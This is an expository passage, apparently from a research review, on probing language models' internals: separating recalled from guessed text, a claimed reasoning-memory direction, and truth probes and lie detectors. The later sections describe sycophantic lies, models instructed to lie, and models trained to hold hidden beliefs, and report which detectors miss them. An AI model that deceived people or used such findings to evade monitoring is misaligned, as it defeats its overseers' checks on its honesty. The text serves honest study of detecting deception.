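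Dentan and colleagues looked for a method that needed less computation to separate passages a model recalls from those it can guess. They trained classifiers on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For a passage of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64 by 64 grid of weights. They combined the heads in each layer into one grid and passed the grids to a convolutional network, a type designed for images, because it can recognise a pattern anywhere in the grid.

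They compared 54 ways of sorting passages into categories and kept the one that the classifiers could learn best. It has three categories:

- Not memorised: the model does not complete the passage exactly.
- Guessed: the model completes it exactly, and the first half largely determines the second, for instance through repetition.
- Recalled: the model completes it exactly, and the first half does not determine the second in this way.

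They scored each scheme by its worst category, using F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the passages in a category and is usually right when it assigns a passage to that category. The new scheme, with three categories, scored 89.0%. An older scheme with four, which treated passages that occur more than a few times in the training data as a separate kind, scored 64.7%. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but the new scheme still scored higher after the researchers corrected for this. They found no sign that frequent repetition in the training data produces a different kind of recall. A software licence that occurs 1,000 times looked much the same in the attention weights as a rarer passage.

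A "significant proportion" of extractable passages belong to the guessed category, so counts of extractable text overstate how much a model has stored.

It is less clear how far the classifier shows this, because the researchers labelled the passages using rules about the text. They counted a passage as guessed if its second half resembled its first, and such repetition also produces diagonal lines in the attention grid. Anyone could therefore separate guessed from recalled passages by comparing the two halves, without looking inside the model. The model may also have memorised some of the repetitive passages. Checking whether a model that had never seen them could complete them would test this directly.

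The classifier relied mostly on lower layers to recognise guessed passages. In these layers, the second half of a passage draws on matching tokens in the first. To recognise recalled passages, it used the last layers and links between neighbouring tokens. This difference reconciles earlier studies that had located memorisation in different parts of a network. However, Dentan and colleagues did not switch off any of these links to see whether recall would stop.

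Other internal signs are not specific to memorising. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applied the final output step of several models to their earlier layers, to see how soon the right next token becomes probable. The probability rose slowly and then jumped in the late layers for both memorised and unmemorised text, so the jump seems to be part of producing any output. The probability was higher for memorised tokens, often by more than 0.5, but text counts as memorised only if the model reproduces it, which already requires a high probability at the end.

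Related work uses probes to detect whether a text was in the training data. According to *From Representation to Readout* (2026), it is still unclear how the signals that reveal this are related to the representations researchers have linked to reciting memorised text.

### A direction between reasoning and memory

A model may also answer a mathematics question from memory if the question appeared in its training data, as leaked test items do. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it reasons or relies on memory. They calculated this direction much as Lepori and colleagues calculated their difference vectors, by subtracting the average activations for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions at the last token before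 the answer. Their examples are "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" for reasoning and a question about the capital of the United States for memory. They assigned some whole datasets to one group, such as school mathematics problems to reasoning and questions about people and places to memory. For MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needs, and the researchers split the questions at the midpoint of the scale.

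In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families, the direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages. Questions that GPT-4o rated higher also tended to lie further along it, with correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for a Mistral model.

The researchers then shifted the activations towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for memory questions. They tuned the size of the shift on separate questions. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, Llama 3 8B improved from 24.2% to 33.5% and Gemma 2 9B from 29.2% to 44.7%. On the memory part, Gemma 2 9B improved from 37.5% to 50.1%. But in 14 of the 24 comparisons the gain was less than three points, and in two of those there was none. The baseline was the unedited model, so part of the gain could come from effects unrelated to reasoning, such as keeping to the expected answer format.

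Another test used 184 questions selected because Llama 3 8B had got them wrong and their position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. After a corrective shift, Llama answered 21% of them correctly. Its score started at zero and could not fall, so the 21% should be compared with the result of random shifts of the same size.

### The kind of question or the way of answering

Hong and colleagues sorted questions by what they seem to require, not by how a model answered them. A direction that separates arithmetic questions from questions about capital cities may therefore reflect the questions' topic, wording or length. They reply that the same direction works for different subjects, languages and formats, which rules out a cue specific to one of these but not a mixture of cues. For instance, reasoning questions in most subjects contain more numbers.

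Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured the effect of such cues using 200 mathematics problems, 200 factual questions and a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. In the first comparison, a classifier that used only question length told the two groups apart with about 96.5% accuracy. Nabi then matched the groups for length and compared several classifiers.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy | AUROC |
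|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Frequencies of its words | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| One direction in the activations | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Activations, with random labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |

AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen mathematics problem higher than a randomly chosen factual question. The direction separated the groups perfectly by this measure, but counting words did almost as well. Their accuracy differed by 15 questions out of 400. Testing with random labels could not reveal that the groups differed in word count, because it only detects memorising by the probe.

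Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A direction recalculated for that version still separated the groups perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old one was only 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. If a single direction switches a model between reasoning and memory, researchers would have to find it again after each round of training.

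In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used probes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to separate three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

This result is less decisive than it sounds, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. A question's source and its type of reasoning were therefore the same label. Removing everything that the source predicts also removes any true difference in reasoning, so the probe had to fail. Questions collected this way cannot separate the two explanations. The paper's intervention is better evidence for the claim in its title. Shifting activations along the probed directions affected the model's reasoning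 no more clearly than random shifts did (p = 0.286).

Hong and colleagues ran one comparison that holds the kind of question constant. GSM8K is a public collection of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Symbolic contains 100 of them in 50 versions each, with different numbers and other details. Shifting the activations away from reasoning lowered scores on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, where a slight shift even raised them. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. Wording and topic can't explain the difference, since the two collections share them. But the altered problems may also be harder, in which case almost any disturbance would lower scores on them more.

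The invented biographies would allow a cleaner test. When the training text mixed biographies with questions about half of the people, the model could have memorised the answers for that half but had to extract the answers for the other half from their biographies. Researchers could ask the same six questions about everyone, train a probe to predict which half a person belongs to, and test it on new names. The questions would have the same wording, length and topic for both halves, and the names would give no clue. Because the people with questions would appear more often in the training text, the others would need extra biographies. Otherwise, the probe might only detect which names appeared more often.

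## True and false statements: whether a probe detects truth or something that accompanies it

A truth probe is a classifier trained to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. It could be useful because models sometimes produce falsehoods even though they appear to contain the right information. But truth is hard to isolate because true statements also tend to be more familiar, more probable as text and more widely repeated than false ones, and a probe that detected any of these properties would usually be right.

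*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave them. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95. A probe that measured only how probable a sentence is would do well on both sets of statements.

### Plain and negated statements

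Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small network with three hidden layers, trained on the activations of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained it on statements about all but one topic and tested it on the remaining topic, so it could not succeed by memorising which statements were true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a probe of the same design on Llama 3.1 8B. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the probe always rates true statements above false ones.

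In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because a model represents how closely two names are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't, so among negated statements, the ones with closely associated names are false.

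Suppose each layer has one activation that follows truth and another that follows whether the city and country belong together. The second is twice as strong as the first in an early layer and half as strong in a later one. We set the probe's weights to half the difference between the activations for the two plain statements, which gives (1, 2) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the later one. A positive score means the probe classifies a statement as true.

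| Statement | True? | Early layer | Score | Later layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |

Both probes are perfect on plain statements. On negated ones, the early probe is always wrong and the later one always right.

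In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using plain statements about cities. The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but they did well from the middle layers on. To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had proposed in defence of truth probes in *Truth is Universal*. The general direction separates true from false in every sentence. The other direction reverses under negation, so for statements about cities it amounts to whether the names belong together. At layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and the general direction explained more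 after that.

Training on all four kinds of statement fixes this. In the early layer of the example, the true statements then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the probe gives no weight to whether the names belong together. A linear probe also can't compute truth by combining that information with the presence of "not", just as it couldn't compute the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and whose turn it was. If a linear probe succeeds on all four kinds, the network has already combined whether the names belong together with whether the statement contains "not".

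Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on plain and negated statements together. To check whether their probes detected only how probable the text was, they also made a control collection of nonfactual text that ends in either the most probable or the 100th most probable word. They report that probes trained on one collection worked on others with different topics and sentence structures, and that larger models had a more general representation of truth. In Llama 2 13B, for example, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", as would be expected if the direction depended on whether x is larger than y. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

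Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the models. They gave Llama 2 13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then replaced activations with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the answer "TRUE" more probable, so the model uses something stored there. The swap alone doesn't show that the stored information represents truth, because Toronto and Canada are also associated with each other. In further interventions, they caused models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false, and the directions they found by subtracting averages affected the output most.

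### A search without labels

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. A probability of truth p should therefore satisfy

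p(x) + p(not x) = 1

For each question, they write one statement x⁺ that answers yes and another, x⁻, that answers no. They then look for a linear probe that minimises the average of

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term enforces the condition. The second penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5, which would also satisfy the condition. The method can separate statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true, since replacing every p with 1 − p satisfies the condition equally well.

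A probe that gives 1 to every statement containing "Yes" and 0 to every statement containing "No" would also reach the minimum loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes this difference from the activations for this reason. But the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge either.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the condition. Given any property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set p to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has that property, and do the opposite when it doesn't.

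| Question | Right answer | p(yes) | p(no) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a horse jump? | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is a tortoise a bird? | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is Paris in Japan? | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both terms are zero for every question, so this probe scores perfectly on the method's own measure, yet it answers only half the questions correctly.

The proof shows that features other than truth can meet the condition, but it does not show that the search will fail to find truth. A linear probe can find the animal rule only if the network's activations already combine the topic with the answer, and there is little reason to expect this of most networks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and in several settings the search found a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect later methods of this kind to have similar trouble,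 for example in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

### Typos and translations

If a probe fails on reworded statements, either the probe or the model's representation could be at fault. Haller and colleagues tried to separate these by training a new probe for each kind of rewording. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was for the model by its perplexity,

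PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. Text that the model finds improbable has a high perplexity.

The probes generally did worse as perplexity rose, across ten models and four collections of statements. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly. Translating the statements hardly changed their perplexity but lowered AUROC more than their perplexity would predict. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on how closely statements superficially resemble the training data.

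Part of the decline may have other causes. A typo can damage the one name on which a statement's truth depends. Unusual word order can change the last word, and the probes read only the activations at that word. But the researchers also asked the models directly whether each statement was true, and on Azaria and Mitchell's statements the performance of this method declined more steeply than that of the probes, which is hard to attribute to a probe. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's performance declined most sharply, while performance on direct questions declined slightly less than in smaller models, so the probe may be partly responsible in that case.

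The retrained probes performed no worse on negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the probes and that the models' representations are sound. Their test can't establish the second point, because a probe trained only on negated statements can learn that closely associated names indicate a false statement, and it will then do well without any representation of truth. Training on plain and negated statements together would rule that out.

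### Errors that come from learned associations

A model may also be wrong because its training text suggested the wrong answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which could lead a model to the correct answer about where he studied or a wrong one about where he was born. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes can detect such errors.

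Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they stopped the model from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. There were 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others. They then trained classifiers to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error.

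| Information used | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probe's 0.93 is weak evidence that it detects truth, because page views score 0.87 without using any activations. The model is usually right about famous subjects and usually guesses about obscure ones, so a probe can do well by detecting whether the model has any information about the subject. On associated errors, where detecting this doesn't help, the probe's score falls to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

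Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected errors that depended on the subject's name. However, they found the same similarity when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The probe still predicted correctness better than chance and better than the answer's probability did, so the activations contain some further information about correctness.

At best, a truth probe can detect what a model represents as true. If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago and nothing in it contradicts this, a probe cannot detect the mistake from its activations.

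### One direction or several

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can tell which kind it has just read can better predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this property. The model first memorised individual facts, and its activations began to separate true from false linearly only much later. In this small model, memorisation didn't prevent a more general representation from forming.

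Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because a model can have some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others for only one. They collected statements that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, or within a fictional world, along with descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of these five kinds worked well on the others.

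The same probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to a science question to match that of a user who claims expertise. The claimed expertise may have served as evidence that led the model to represent the new answer as correct, in which case the probes were right not to flag it.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on one kind may miss it. But in one of their datasets the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements are labelled as lies. A direction that fits those labels as well as the ordinary ones can't simply track whether a statement is true. It may track whether a statement is honest in a given situation, or it may combine several narrower directions, as Ying and colleagues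 also suggest. Testing the probe on a kind of lie absent from its training data, as Barenholtz did with continents, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Their interventions worked better along the narrower directions. On factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, shifting activations along most of these directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Marks and Tegmark's successful interventions, which used directions derived from plain factual statements.

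The difficulty of the statements also affects how well a probe works. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." When tested on lists of five cities, it reached an AUROC of only 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. A two-city statement can be checked by looking up each city, without counting, so the first probe may have learned a signal that disappears when the model has to keep count. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the directions that probes found.

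### A dataset that separates truth from obedience

Labels identify a property only to the extent that the data separates it from other properties that tend to occur with it. In chat models, disobedience is another property that tends to occur with falsehood, because developers train these models to be honest, and a false answer usually also disobeys an instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing probes confuse falsehood with disobedience.

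Their main collection contains 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, like a conspiracy theorist. A probe could separate these answers by detecting which instructions the model had received, so the researchers also placed both answers after the character's instructions.

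Three further tests set truth against one companion at a time:

- Probability: the model reads a quiz in which false answers earn points, until a false answer becomes more probable than a true one.
- A character's belief: the instructions say that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply need not agree with her.
- Obedience: the instructions demand a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", or the other way round when they demand round brackets.

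The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe trained on | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Probability | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Pairs of honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
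| Facts plus conflicting instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes were trained on negated statements, so they should not rely on which names belong together. They still rated the false answer that followed the instruction as truer about nine times out of ten. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which differs mainly in its training data. These examples illustrate that data.

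| Instruction | Reply | True? | Names belong together? | Obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a fact | Krasnodar is in Russia | yes | yes | yes |
| State a fact | Krasnodar is in South Africa | no | no | no |
| State a fact | Krasnodar is not in Russia | no | yes | no |
| State a fact | Krasnodar is not in South Africa | yes | no | yes |
| Always answer No | Does oxygen have the symbol O? Yes | yes | yes | no |
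| Always answer No | Does oxygen have the symbol O? No | no | yes | yes |

A probe that labels a reply as true whenever the names belong together gets the first two rows right but fails on both negated statements. A probe that labels a reply as true whenever the reply obeys the instruction gets all of the first four rows right, so those rows can't show that it learned the wrong property. It fails on the oxygen rows, where the true answer disobeys the instruction. Only a probe that follows truth fits all six rows. The oxygen rows also separate truth from probability, since a model told to answer "No" gives that false answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers.

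The probe's perfect scores on the probability and obedience tests are unsurprising, because its training data separated exactly these properties from truth. Its 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence that it detects truth, because its training data contained no characters. But truth is probably accompanied by other properties that these tests don't cover. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three special tests, yet reached only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions. Something other than the three tested properties must have caused that low score.

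One other property still accompanies truth throughout the collection. The researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant answered wrongly, so a true answer is always the one the assistant would normally give. They did this because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's usual belief. A high score on these questions therefore can't show whether a probe would recognise a true answer to a question that the assistant gets wrong, and the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied suggest that it often would not.

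*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, both probes and a detector based on the models' output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning the models wrote before answering still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage, because the study had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.
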